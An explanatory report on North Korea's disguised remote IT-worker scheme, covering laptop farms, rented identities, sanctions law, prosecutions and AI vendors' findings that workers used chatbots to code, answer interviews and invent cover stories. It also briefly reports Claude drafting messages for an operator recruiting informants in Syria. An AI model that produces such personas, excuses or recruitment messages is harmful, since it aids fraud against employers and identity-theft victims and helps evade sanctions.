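# AI and disguised remote work as a way around sanctions and export controls

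## How disguised remote work earns money and opens access to technology

North Korea is one of the world's most heavily sanctioned countries, and its government earns part of its foreign currency by having programmers work for foreign companies under false names. The programmers pose as Americans, Ukrainians, Japanese or other foreigners, work from China, Russia or North Korea, and give most of their pay to the state body that employs them. Yena Kim and Donghee Kim of South Korea's National Security Research Institute trace the practice to around 2017 in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. Such work spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, when companies became used to hiring people they had never met.

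The fullest public account of disguised remote work by North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The Team, a group of eleven governments, estimates that the work brought in between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. How much artificial intelligence changes this business depends on which parts of it were hard before AI.

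### From a false name to a salary

Governments call these programmers remote information technology (IT) workers. Before applying for jobs, a worker needs an identity to use. Some steal, rent or buy a real person's identity. Others use a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details and often includes an AI-made photograph. A company that supplied information to the Monitoring Team found Ukrainian brokers selling packages of verified accounts on freelance, networking and payment sites for about $120 to $160. Analysts in one of the Team's governments suspect that Ukrainian names are popular because Western firms have wanted to help Ukrainians since the Russian invasion of 2022.

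Workers then answer job advertisements, bid for projects on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, or approach clients in chat groups where nobody checks documents. They also need references, which those with several identities can supply themselves. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that sells protection against such intrusions, told the Monitoring Team about one worker who ran at least twelve personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024 and had some of them vouch for others.

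The interview is harder, because a live person has to match the papers. The U.S. Department of State, U.S. Department of the Treasury and FBI noted in their *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) that remote IT workers prefer text chat to video. When an employer insists on video, a stand-in may appear in the worker's place. In the CSIS essay, Kim and Kim describe stand-ins who appeared briefly while the worker blamed a technical fault and moved the conversation to phone or chat.

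Companies usually mail a laptop to a new remote employee's home, so a worker in Shenyang who claims to live in Texas needs someone in the United States to receive it. This is where the scheme depends most on facilitators, people outside North Korea who supply the workers with identities, equipment, addresses or payment channels. A facilitator in the employer's country receives the laptop and keeps it running, often beside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker operates it from abroad, and the connection appears to come from an ordinary household. The FBI warned in May 2024 that facilitators in the United States had also attended online meetings for workers, opened bank accounts for them and helped them pay for services, including AI models. Only some of these facilitators knew whom they were helping. Freelance jobs may not require a company laptop, but one team in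 Laos still borrowed computers in Ukraine to hide its location.

Much of the work that disguised workers do is good enough to keep clients for years. Developers from the Laos team, which answers to North Korea's defence ministry through a company named Chonsurim, freelanced for one American maker of customer-management software for eight years, until November 2024. Another member, posing as a Ukrainian, earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year. But the workers' skills are sometimes inadequate. In 2021, an American cryptocurrency firm dismissed a Chonsurim worker soon after hiring because the project missed its milestones. Workers often hold several jobs at once, and their managers sometimes hire foreign freelancers to do part of the work or talk to customers. Most of these freelancers don't know who employs them.

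The employer pays in cryptocurrency or into an account in the borrowed name. A facilitator may keep a share. The rest passes through other people's accounts, often in China, until a broker turns it into cash or a bank deposit that North Koreans control. The team then sends its earnings to its parent agency.

### Who does the work

North Korean remote IT workers come from the top of a competitive school system. Specialist secondary schools select talented pupils early, and about 30,000 students were studying computing and communications at three leading universities when the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI wrote their guidance. The agencies estimated that an IT worker abroad earns at least ten times as much as a North Korean in a foreign factory or on a building site. At the time, the IT workers' main employer overseas was a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which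 controls the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. Other teams belong to the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry or the ruling party.

For early 2025, the Monitoring Team estimated that there were 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, 150 to 300 in Russia and 20 to 40 in Laos, with a few in four African countries and an unknown number in Cambodia. In 2023, United Nations experts had estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. Part of the drop may be real, since China sent groups of workers home during 2024 and North Korea has been moving the work inside its own borders. But the Team sees the spread of the estimates as a sign of how hard the workers are to count. The number abroad may rise again as more go to Russia. Early in 2025, Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean labourers of all kinds, and the Team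 thought that 350 to 1,800 IT workers could arrive that year, many on student visas.

The workers live together abroad. One company of fifteen slept in the dormitory of a clothing factory in Dandong, on the Chinese side of the border, and built gambling websites in groups of four. The Laos team worked from an apartment complex in Vientiane, where experienced members taught newcomers programming and English before leaving.

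A manager heads each team, finds the identity papers and payment accounts, and is responsible for meeting a monthly quota of at least $10,000 per worker. But one manager in Russia asked some people for as little as $3,500 and others for as much as $100,000. The Ministry of State Security, North Korea's secret police, helps enforce ideological discipline and deter defections. The 2022 guidance describes long hours, close surveillance and little freedom of movement among North Korean labourers abroad, and counts some of them as victims of forced labour.

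Workers hand over most of the money they earn. According to the Monitoring Team, a worker must normally give half of the income to the parent organisation, and the government, superiors and partners take further cuts. The worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent, or $500 to $1,000 in a month when they just meet the $10,000 quota. Some workers have to use their own money to make up the payments. This is consistent with an earlier estimate by the US agencies that the state withholds up to 90 percent of overseas wages.

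### Money for the state, access for whoever wants it

Nearly every successful placement earns the North Korean state dollars, yuan or other money that foreign sellers accept. The parent agencies spend at least part of it on weapons, and some on construction and consumer goods. The earnings are mixed with other funds, so nobody can trace a particular salary to a particular missile, and the evidence for a link to the weapons programme is mainly who owns the teams. The case in the Monitoring Team's evidence that comes closest to showing a direct link is Ryugyong Technology Company, which belongs to the Munitions Industry Department. Its IT workers held jobs at more than eight foreign companies in 2025, while other staff tried to buy drone parts and had diagrams of missile guidance circuits. The Team judged it likely that the programmers' earnings paid for some of the purchases.

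A programmer's job also requires access to passwords and source code (the readable instructions from which a program is built), and often to customer data. In 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI thought North Korean IT workers were unlikely to hack anyone themselves, although some had passed their access to colleagues who did. By 2025 the Monitoring Team had concluded that IT workers also carry out malicious operations. The gambling-site builders in Dandong copied account information from clients' databases and sold it. From late October 2024 Mandiant observed more extortion, in which recently dismissed workers threatened to publish a former employer's data or give it to a competitor. It also tracked twelve personas that used recruitment agencies to seek work at European defence subcontractors and other government suppliers.

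Disguised remote work can earn money without exposing sensitive technology, and it can expose technology while earning little. A worker can earn well from a gambling site without seeing anything a government would want to protect, while a badly paid contract at a defence supplier may expose designs worth far more than the wage. The two harms also need different remedies, because dismissing the worker ends the income but does nothing about files already taken.

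### What the law forbids

Two United Nations Security Council resolutions deal with North Korean labour abroad. Resolution 2375, adopted in September 2017, bars states from giving North Koreans work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves the case in advance (UN Security Council, 2017). It exempts people who already had written contracts. It also requires states to close joint ventures with North Korean firms, with a few exceptions.

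Resolution 2397 followed in December, after a ballistic missile launch. The resolution, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), requires states to send home every North Korean earning income in their territory, along with the government attachés who monitor them. States had 24 months, until 22 December 2019. The requirement does not apply to the host country's own nationals, or to people whom refugee or human rights law protects from return.

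These labour rules are weak here because they rely on the country where the worker lives to act. China has sent some workers back but still hosts more of them than any other country. The Monitoring Team reports that one of the team's member governments gave China details of four IT teams in 2024 and saw no sign of action. The rules also don't help with a programmer working from Pyongyang, who is already in North Korea. The relevant UN measure for that worker is the asset freeze, which covers the earnings of designated agencies and of anyone acting for them (a designation places a person or organisation on a government or UN sanctions list).

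American sanctions apply directly to employers. Executive orders block the property of the North Korean government and ruling party, and allow the Treasury to designate people who work for North Korea in the IT industry or help those who do. In 2018 it designated Yanbian Silverstar, a nominally Chinese technology company controlled by North Koreans. A company that hires a North Korean programmer by mistake has also dealt with a sanctioned state. The Treasury's sanctions office applies strict liability in civil cases, so it can penalise the company even if the company did not know whom it was hiring. The maximum penalty is a fixed statutory sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The office considers what the company knew when deciding how severe to be, but criminal law punishes only wilful violations, with up to 20 years in prison.

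Hunton (2022) warned employers that they could breach US sanctions by engaging these workers inadvertently. Baker McKenzie (2026) repeated the warning after eleven governments issued a joint alert in July 2026, and added that export controls could apply too. Both law firms sell compliance advice, but they are right about the civil rule. The rule also gives a company that discovers a North Korean on its payroll a legal reason to keep quiet. In their CSIS essay, Kim and Kim list legal exposure among the things that discourage disclosure.

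Export controls, a separate body of law from sanctions, restrict which technology may go to which country, regardless of who pays for it. Under the American deemed export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, a company in Ohio needs a licence before it lets an Iranian engineer on a work visa read the controlled source code of a drone's navigation system, because the rule treats this as an export to Iran even if the code never leaves Ohio.

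If the engineer is really a North Korean in Shenyang, reading the code through a laptop in Ohio, the code has also left the country. That is both an ordinary export to China and a release to a North Korean national, and the company never applied for a licence because it thought it was dealing with an American in the United States. Export controls don't cover published material, so a worker who only edits open-source software may create a sanctions problem without creating an export-control one.

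### Who watches, now that the UN panel has gone

Until 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions and reported on them twice a year. It first described the IT workers in 2019. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024 and the panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions resolutions stayed in force.

Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to continue the old panel's work: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military support for Russia, as Newsday noted, and its second covered hacking and IT work. The Team is outside the UN and cannot bind anyone. The old panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, but the Team consists only of the United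 States and its partners, and for many claims it cites only an unnamed member government. Security companies and Upwork, which have commercial interests in the subject, also contributed. The Team says it checked its material against multiple sources. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a specialist website on North Korea, commends the second report for bringing together evidence scattered across UN, company and open-source investigations, and for linking the workers to named front companies. No public source is better for names, places and company structures, but outsiders cannot check much of the report.

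### Other countries, other reasons to hide

North Korea is an extreme case, so its gains from disguised remote work are only a partial guide to what other restricted countries could gain. Sanctions on North Korea cover almost all trade and finance, and the UN ban on its labour applies everywhere. Russia and Iran face broad sanctions but no worldwide ban on their citizens' labour. The American embargo on Iran is close to total, but many other countries apply narrower rules. China mostly faces controls on particular technologies, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them, and on listed companies and military users.

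| Country | Main restriction | Can foreign companies hire its people openly? | What a false identity could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Comprehensive sanctions, including the UN labour ban | Almost never | Any paid job, and whatever access comes with it |
| Iran | Broad sanctions, with a near-total US embargo | US companies mostly cannot hire people living in Iran; many others can | American clients, services and technology |
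| Russia | Broad sanctions on banks, companies, sectors and technologies | Often, if no sanctioned person or bank is involved | Payments and technology that the sanctions block |
| China | Controls on particular technologies and users | Yes | Controlled technology; the wage alone needs no disguise |

A Chinese programmer can usually earn an ordinary foreign salary legally, so evidence about North Korean payrolls is of little help in understanding how China might obtain restricted technology. The same methods could still be used for that purpose, because a false name and a borrowed address can get someone an account with a cloud provider as well as a job.

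Several steps of the scheme consist of producing text, pictures, speech or code: inventing a persona, writing applications, answering an interviewer and doing the work itself. Kim and Kim already report AI-written résumés and faked video in interviews. Other steps need a person who will take in a laptop, a document that passes a check, or a bank account that stays open long enough to collect the pay. Which of these steps can AI make cheaper or less risky?

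## The Arizona laptop farm: what the scheme needed before AI

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her house in Litchfield Park, Arizona, until the FBI searched it in October 2023. She helped remote IT workers get jobs at 309 American companies and two international ones. The case is one of the largest of its kind that the US Justice Department has prosecuted. Two of her three years in the business came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the case is a good guide to what the scheme needed when people did all the work themselves.

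### Three years in Litchfield Park

Someone recruited Chapman through LinkedIn in 2020 to "be the U.S. face" of a company, according to AZPM's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). She then helped the workers verify stolen identities, received the laptops that employers mailed to her, installed software and helped the workers log in from abroad, according to the prosecutors' sentencing memo cited in Gerut's *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (2025). She put a note on each laptop naming the company and the matching identity, since a worker who used the wrong identity could have exposed the scheme. At one point she hired two assistants to help with the workload.

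Chapman shipped 49 laptops and other devices to China, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria, and sent 35 packages to the border city of Dandong. Some employers paid wages straight into her bank accounts, while others sent payroll cheques in the stolen names, which she forged and deposited before passing the money on.

Chapman told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved, but she knew some of the work was illegal. An Ars Technica article, *North Korean hackers ran US-based “laptop farm” from Arizona woman’s home*, quotes a chat about the forms that new employees in the United States must complete to show they are allowed to work there. Chapman was happy to mail the forms but didn't want to fill them in. She wrote: "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents."

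*Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (IRS, 2025) lists a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a Silicon Valley technology company among the employers. The workers collected job postings from companies they particularly wanted to enter. They also tried three times to get into two US government agencies, but those attempts were "discovered and thwarted", according to the indictment quoted by CNN (2024).

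The workers used the identities of 68 Americans. Many of these people then appeared in government records as owing tax on wages they had never earned, and one could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using that person's Social Security number.

FBI special agent David Booth's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* (2024) describes how an American cybersecurity firm received a tip in September 2023 that someone had updated a former contractor's LinkedIn page from an internet address associated with a North Korean espionage group. The firm checked its other contractors and found eight more who had behaved similarly. Staffing agencies had supplied all nine. Three of the nine identities matched computers in Chapman's house, where the FBI found more than 90 laptops on 27 October. Booth does not explain what first led the agents to her. When Chapman learned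 of the search, she deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers.

She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. In July, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison, six months less than the nine years prosecutors wanted. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,556 that was due to go to the North Koreans, and to pay $176,850, the amount she had earned in fees.

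### What one placement earned

The workers received more than $17.1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* (2025). That averages about $55,300 for each of the 309 American companies, or about $55,000 if the two international companies are included.

This average is the total that a company paid, however long the job lasted. A programmer with a salary of $110,000 would earn it in six months, but some placements were much shorter. One disguised worker, who used a different facilitator, worked for a luxury retail chain for less than seven weeks in late 2023. Some companies paid more than the average. According to a Justice Department indictment from January 2025, workers got jobs at 64 companies, and ten of these paid at least $866,255 in total, an average of about $87,000 each.

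The average per company is also a poor guide to what a worker earned. Chapman's workers held jobs at between four and five companies per stolen identity and earned about $250,000 per identity over three years. Some held these jobs one after another and others at the same time. Nobody has said how many workers used the 68 names, so income per person can't be calculated.

The revenue total is also uncertain. When prosecutors announced the charges in the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), they put the revenue at $6.8 million or more from over 300 companies, or about $22,000 per company. Nine months later, the revenue figure was two and a half times as large, while the number of companies was almost the same. The later figure is better, and its average of roughly $50,000 per company also fits the Massachusetts prosecution, where the Justice Department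 counted over $5 million from more than 100 companies. But an average will be too low if investigators have traced only part of the money.

Chapman charged the North Koreans only about 1 percent of the revenue, or roughly $59,000 a year, for the use of an American house with someone in it all day.

### Renting out names and addresses

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian in Kyiv, was another supplier. His website, Upworksell, sold and rented accounts in other people's names. Customers could get a profile on a freelance marketplace, an account with an online payment company, a phone number, a payment card, or a place in the United States to keep a laptop. Booth found a spreadsheet in Didenko's email with about 871 identities. At least three American laptop farms, in Virginia, Tennessee and California, worked with Didenko and held about 79 computers. Didenko's payment accounts had taken in about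 $920,000 since July 2018.

Many of the people whose names Didenko rented out seem to have agreed to it. They had posed for photographs with their identity documents and a handwritten, dated sign, as some platforms require. Some also served as stand-ins in video interviews. In January 2020, a customer asked whether a woman Didenko was offering could pass an interview using her own technical knowledge. Didenko replied that stand-ins usually could not: "you write – they answer". The customer could pay extra for a man who spoke good English.

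Didenko had a technical manager to deal with laptops that went offline and a finance manager who reminded customers to pay their rent. The people who hosted the laptops earned little. Didenko paid one host in Virginia $2,031 over most of 2023, usually $100 at a time, while charging customers $200 a month for each laptop.

Some customers used both suppliers. In September 2023, a laptop that one customer had sent to Didenko's address in Virginia sat there for days without a connection. The customer lost patience and told Didenko to send it on to Chapman, and by 6 October it was running. The FBI searched Chapman's house three weeks later.

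Didenko suspected that some of the customers were connected to North Korea, and in March 2023 asked one of them whether any of the programmers were there. A year later, someone using Didenko's name and contact details wrote to a tip line about North Korean programmers. Polish police detained Didenko in May 2024, the United States seized the website, and Poland extradited Didenko that December. In November 2025, Didenko pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. A five-year sentence followed in February 2026. The Justice Department said that workers had used the stolen identities to get jobs at 40 American companies. CyberScoop reported that investigators had counted more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts by the time of the sentencing.

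Didenko's customers earned much less per company than Chapman's. The Justice Department put their pay at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and even $1 million from 40 companies would be only $25,000 per company. The jobs may have been shorter or paid less, or investigators may have found less of the money.

### Are the farms getting smaller?

On 30 June 2025, the Justice Department announced actions against laptop farms in 16 states. Agents had searched 29 "known or suspected" farms, as MeriTalk describes them, and seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. The announcement covered actions since October 2024, according to Mahoning Matters' *Feds uncover remote tech workers scheme to benefit North Korea*. From 10 to 17 June, the FBI searched 21 sites in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North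 Korean IT worker schemes* (2025).

That is between six and seven laptops per site. Chapman had more than 90 in one house, and Didenko's three farms had about 26 each. It would make sense for the North Koreans to spread their laptops out after losing so many in a single search. Didenko had already begun to do something similar in October 2023, sending customers' new computers to Tennessee instead of Virginia.

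But the numbers don't prove that farms have shrunk. Chapman's was exceptionally large, which is one reason it became famous. A nationwide sweep will also pick up small farms that would never have drawn so much attention on their own, and some of the suspected sites may have held few laptops or none.

Later prosecutions don't settle the question either. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced more guilty pleas by facilitators. Crowell & Moring (2025), a law firm that advises companies on such risks, says these cases involved more than 136 American companies. In May 2026 the department reported the sentencing of another facilitator, Matthew Isaac Knoot, in Tennessee. Cases like these take years to reach court, so they mostly show what farms were like some time ago. The indictment of January 2025, for example, covers work that began in 2018. The cases show no sign that facilitators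 have become hard to find, and there is some reason to think that the newer farms are smaller and more scattered.

### What AI could replace

The Chapman and Didenko cases give a fairly complete list of what a remote IT worker needed. The last column of the table shows whether an AI model could produce each item directly.

| What the worker needed | Where it came from | Could AI produce it? |
|---|---|---|
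| An address in the employer's country | Chapman's house; Didenko's hosts | No |
| Someone to receive laptops and keep them running | Chapman and two assistants; Didenko's hosts and technical manager | No |
| A real person's identity | Theft, or people who rented out their names | No |
| A bank or payment account | Chapman's own accounts; accounts that Didenko sold or rented | No |
| Someone to appear in person | Usually nobody | No |
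| A face and voice for video interviews | The worker or a paid stand-in | Partly |
| Pictures of identity documents | Forgers; one customer paid $80 for a driver's licence | Yes, but the details must still pass checks |
| Résumés, cover letters and profiles | The workers, with guides and samples | Yes |
| Answers to interview questions | Scripts, or a worker typing to a stand-in | Yes |
| Programming and messages to colleagues | The workers | Increasingly |

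Before AI, the workers put a lot of effort into written material for applications and interviews. In November 2023, a cybersecurity firm found documents online that it attributed with high confidence to the same North Korean group. They included guides to writing cover letters and résumés, sample résumés, interview scripts and job advertisements. Three of the American employers in the advertisements later turned out to have laptops in Chapman's house. A chatbot can now write a cover letter, résumé and interview script in a few minutes and fit them to each vacancy. It can also suggest answers during an interview, so the worker would not have to type them to a stand-in.

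AI can help with only part of a false identity, because the identity depends on records that someone else keeps as well as on images. Didenko rejected a photo that one customer supplied for a passport because "it will be clear that this is a fake passport". An image model could probably have fixed the photo. But Didenko also advised customers to use accounts that belonged to real people, which were safer than accounts in an invented name. A real person's Social Security number matches a government record, and AI cannot create that record by generating a convincing image of a card.

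The same customer of Didenko's ran into a different limit, a fingerprint requirement, after taking the identity of a man from Texas. Someone using that identity and a driver's licence with another man's face got a job at a Maryland staffing company, on a contract for a government agency. The agency then needed fingerprints, but when Booth spoke to the staffing company in April 2024, five months after the hiring, the worker was on "disability leave" and still hadn't given any.

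The workers got jobs at more than 300 companies using scripts, forged documents and hired English speakers, so the scheme didn't need AI. But AI can reduce the time and skill that each application and each job takes. If the workers use the time they save to win more jobs with employers who mail out laptops, they will need more addresses, names and bank accounts, and more people like Chapman willing to risk prison for about 1 percent of the money.

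## Workers who relied on Claude to keep their programming jobs

A disguised worker who gets a job still has to do it, and before AI that usually took a trained programmer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a group of North Korean remote IT workers who seemed to depend on Claude, the company's own AI model, for almost everything they did at work. Anthropic concluded that North Korea no longer has to train people for years before they can earn a programmer's salary abroad. Its data on how the workers used Claude are valuable, but they don't establish that conclusion.

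### What the workers asked Claude to do

Anthropic started from accounts that recent public reporting had exposed, and found more using information other organisations shared privately. It says only that there were "a large number" of accounts. Its investigators sorted the activity into four kinds.

| Type of use | Share of activity | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of websites and apps that users see, with common toolkits such as React |
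| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, algorithms and general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching and practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server software and the interfaces through which programs exchange data |

Programming of all kinds therefore made up 90 percent of the activity. Anthropic separately estimated that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with active employment. It doesn't explain how the two figures relate. Some of the programming outside that 80 percent may have been for sample projects or coding tests for job applicants.

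The categories add up to 100 percent, but none obviously covers emails to colleagues, invented career histories or cover letters, all of which Anthropic describes in the same case. It is unclear whether the percentages are of conversations, messages or something else. Still, the figures make it fairly clear that these people used Claude much more to do jobs than to find them.

Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated prompts, which imitate the users' requests without reproducing them. In one, a user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed on a computer. Another user doesn't recognise a standard line of text that tells a program where to find a database and how to log in. A third asks what a message about somebody's first picnic of the season means. Another prompt asks how to use Outlook, and a user whose résumé lists a master's degree from the University of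 Manchester asks whether the university teaches computer science.

Anthropic concluded from requests like these that the workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. It wrote that they still passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers.

### Was training ever the limit?

North Korea used to prepare its IT workers through years of specialised study at its leading universities. Anthropic thinks this probably limited the scheme to the number of workers the government could train. The people in Anthropic's sample lacked the skills that such training should give them, but they held engineering jobs anyway. Anthropic therefore concludes that Claude and similar models have "effectively removed this constraint".

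If that is right, North Korea could recruit from a much larger part of its population. Defections and arrests would also do less damage, because it could replace the workers quickly. Other sanctioned countries could copy the scheme without first building specialist schools.

But a lack of training may not have been what limited the number of workers. North Korea's leading universities had about 30,000 computing and communications students in 2022, and the highest estimate of its IT workers abroad, from 2023, was 10,000. Many of the students would have lacked the skill or the English for the work, and the state also needs programmers at home. Even so, it seems to have had many more people with some training than it used for this work.

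Other shortages could explain the gap. Like a top graduate, a beginner with Claude needs a false identity, a facilitator and a manager whom the state trusts.

A narrower version of Anthropic's argument is more convincing. Training may have limited how many workers could do well-paid jobs, even if it didn't limit how many North Korea could send. AI would then mainly raise what an average graduate can earn, and the total number of workers might not change much.

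### Judging skill from prompts

Anthropic's data covered only people who used Claude, so workers who wrote code unaided or used another company's model would not appear in it. The search also began with accounts that others had already exposed, so it may have found careless workers more often than careful ones.

The questions people ask an AI model are also weak evidence of their ability. Experienced programmers often look up simple commands, and they ask AI models to explain code because that is quicker than working it out themselves. One of the simulated prompts is a question about how to set up Kafka, which passes streams of data between programs, on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Many competent engineers would want help with that. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects online, reported in February 2026 that a North Korean malware developer had used ChatGPT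 and the AI coding tool Cursor to improve a program for disguising malicious code, a task few beginners would attempt.

Anthropic's wording also varies. It says in one place that the workers "do not appear to be able" to write code without Claude, and in another that they "cannot" build basic parts of a web page without step-by-step guidance. The prompts support the cautious version at most, since nobody watched the workers try without help. If they could not do their jobs without Claude, many should have lost them soon after Anthropic banned their accounts, unless they switched to another model. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to them.

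The evidence that the workers did their jobs well is also incomplete. An AI company can see what its users type, but not what their managers think of the work. Anthropic names no employers and gives no salaries or lengths of employment. Its mention of jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the United States by revenue, comes from public reporting.

North Koreans held remote IT jobs before AI could have made much difference. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (June 2025), named after the company's label for these workers, cites a US government finding that several Fortune 500 companies employed them between 2020 and 2022. ChatGPT came out near the end of that period.

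Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the case, because a model that can turn a beginner into an employable engineer is an attractive product, even if the beginner uses it to commit fraud.

### Highly skilled, according to eleven governments

The governments that issued a joint warning in July 2026 had a higher opinion of the workers' skills. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) hosts, says the workers "often possess high-level skills", ranging from web pages and mobile apps to blockchain software. Some had also written their own automated systems for trading foreign currency. Microsoft likewise called the workers "highly skilled" and reported that some of the companies they deceived had considered them among their most talented employees.

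The alert gives no figures, and its description may partly reflect what governments knew about earlier workers. But the alert and Anthropic's account of its own sample could both be right, because "often" allows for many weak programmers, who are the most likely to ask Claude what a line of code means.

Some independent evidence suggests that North Korean teams include such people. GitLab examined malware that North Koreans had hidden in software projects and found some of it so clumsily assembled that it might run twice, which GitLab took as a sign that some of the operators had low technical proficiency. Malware distributors and workers holding programming jobs are different groups, but they overlap. One malware distributor also kept documents and code for contract software work.

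Teams can hide these differences from an employer. According to the IC3 alert, North Koreans often operate one account together, and the person a client talks to may change with the time of day. A strong programmer could therefore handle the interview and the hardest problems while a weaker colleague does routine work with Claude. The team in Laos taught newcomers programming and English on the job, so it already made some use of people who weren't fully trained.

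A worker who writes good Python may never have used Go, and a question about a picnic is evidence of poor English rather than poor programming. Anthropic therefore most likely saw a mixture of weak programmers and capable ones working outside their own field or in a foreign language. Nobody has published an estimate of how many belong to each group.

### Can AI save a weak programmer's job?

OpenAI had described similar behaviour six months before Anthropic. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2025) reported on users who, after apparently finding work, had OpenAI's models write code, solve technical problems and draft messages to coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked odd hours or logged in from countries where they weren't supposed to be. Such excuses may matter as much as good code for keeping a job, because a competent programmer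 can still lose one by arousing suspicion. OpenAI cautioned that it could see only a small portion of the activity. It could not establish the nationalities of the users behind a later set of accounts, which had mostly produced application materials and were described in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025).

By March 2026 the practice seemed routine. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes remote IT workers who used AI to answer technical questions and generate pieces of code, which let them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". Many of their requests, such as for help replying to an email, were the same as those of ordinary office workers, so this use is hard to detect from the prompts alone.

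These accounts come from companies that sell AI models or security products, but they agree on what the workers ask for. None of the companies has measured how much difference the answers make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this difference uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor does with AI than without it. Estimating the uplift here would require comparing how long similar workers kept similar jobs with and without AI.

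In 2021, an American cryptocurrency firm dismissed a developer over missed milestones. A good coding model might well have saved that job, but some of the developer's colleagues kept one American client for eight years, mostly without such models. These older cases suggest only that AI probably helps the weaker workers most, and the size of the effect is unknown.

### Can a skilled programmer hold more jobs?

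AI could also help workers who can already do the job without it. A capable programmer who finishes a week's tasks in two days can spend the rest of the week working for a second employer. Anthropic wrote that each worker can "likely" now hold several jobs at once, which "would have been impossible without AI assistance". It gave no data on this, and the claim that it was impossible without AI is wrong as a general statement, since some of Christina Chapman's workers held several jobs at once under one stolen identity, in a scheme that began two years before ChatGPT.

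It is difficult to tell how many jobs one person does. Several people may share an identity, which is one reason IC3 advises job platforms in its alert to look for accounts with unnaturally long working hours. One person may also have many identities, and GitLab found a worker who controlled 21. Nisos' *DPRK employment fraud operation* reports at least 76 job offers to a team of up to 22 people in about nine months, but the team may not have accepted them all.

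Income is a better test because income per worker should rise if AI lets each worker do more paid work, unless pay falls at the same time. GitLab found the financial records of a team in Beijing that built websites and mobile apps under false identities. Its manager, Kil-Nam Kang, recorded the team's earnings from the beginning of 2022 to September 2025. The team took in $1.64 million over that period, against a target of $1.88 million. Each member apart from Kang brought in an average of about $14,000 a quarter.

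Earnings were highest in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and lowest in the third quarter of 2025, when each member still brought in more than $11,000. If AI made the team more productive, something else must have outweighed the gain. GitLab thinks public awareness of North Korean workers may have made business harder. Competition could be another reason, since honest freelancers can use the same AI tools to work faster or charge less.

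These are the only records here that cover the same workers before and after good AI models became available, and they show no sign of the gain that Anthropic expected. But one small team isn't enough to settle the question, particularly as GitLab doesn't say how much AI the team used. The team's income might have fallen further without AI.

### Writing like a native speaker

There is much stronger evidence that AI removes language errors. Microsoft observed that the workers' résumés and other employment documents became more polished over time and no longer had grammatical mistakes. It later reported that, after starting work, they used AI to translate messages and documents and to keep a consistent tone across emails, chats and documentation.

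Consistency matters because several people may write under one name. GitLab found that Kang's team in Beijing kept notes on the people whose identities it used, with samples of their writing and descriptions of their temperaments, so that one member could take over a project from another. An AI model can imitate a writing style from a few samples, so a new member no longer needs to study them.

Workers also know that text can be too polished. In one of Anthropic's simulated prompts, a user asks for a summary of past work experience in simple English, without words that sound like AI. The IC3 alert still lists unnatural phrasing as a warning sign, but it also warns that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. An employer who relies on bad grammar to spot false identities will therefore miss many of these workers and wrongly suspect honest applicants who write in a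 second language.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a case outside the North Korean scheme, in which a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. For several days, Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Writing to colleagues about a software project is easier than that, but speaking to them on a call is harder, and the alert still lists a refusal to join video meetings as a warning sign.

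### From pieces of code to whole projects

The North Korean workers whom Anthropic described in 2025 asked Claude for help one step at a time. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, contains no case of North Korean remote work. The workers may still have been using Claude, since Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases. But the report does show that people had begun to hand over much more programming.

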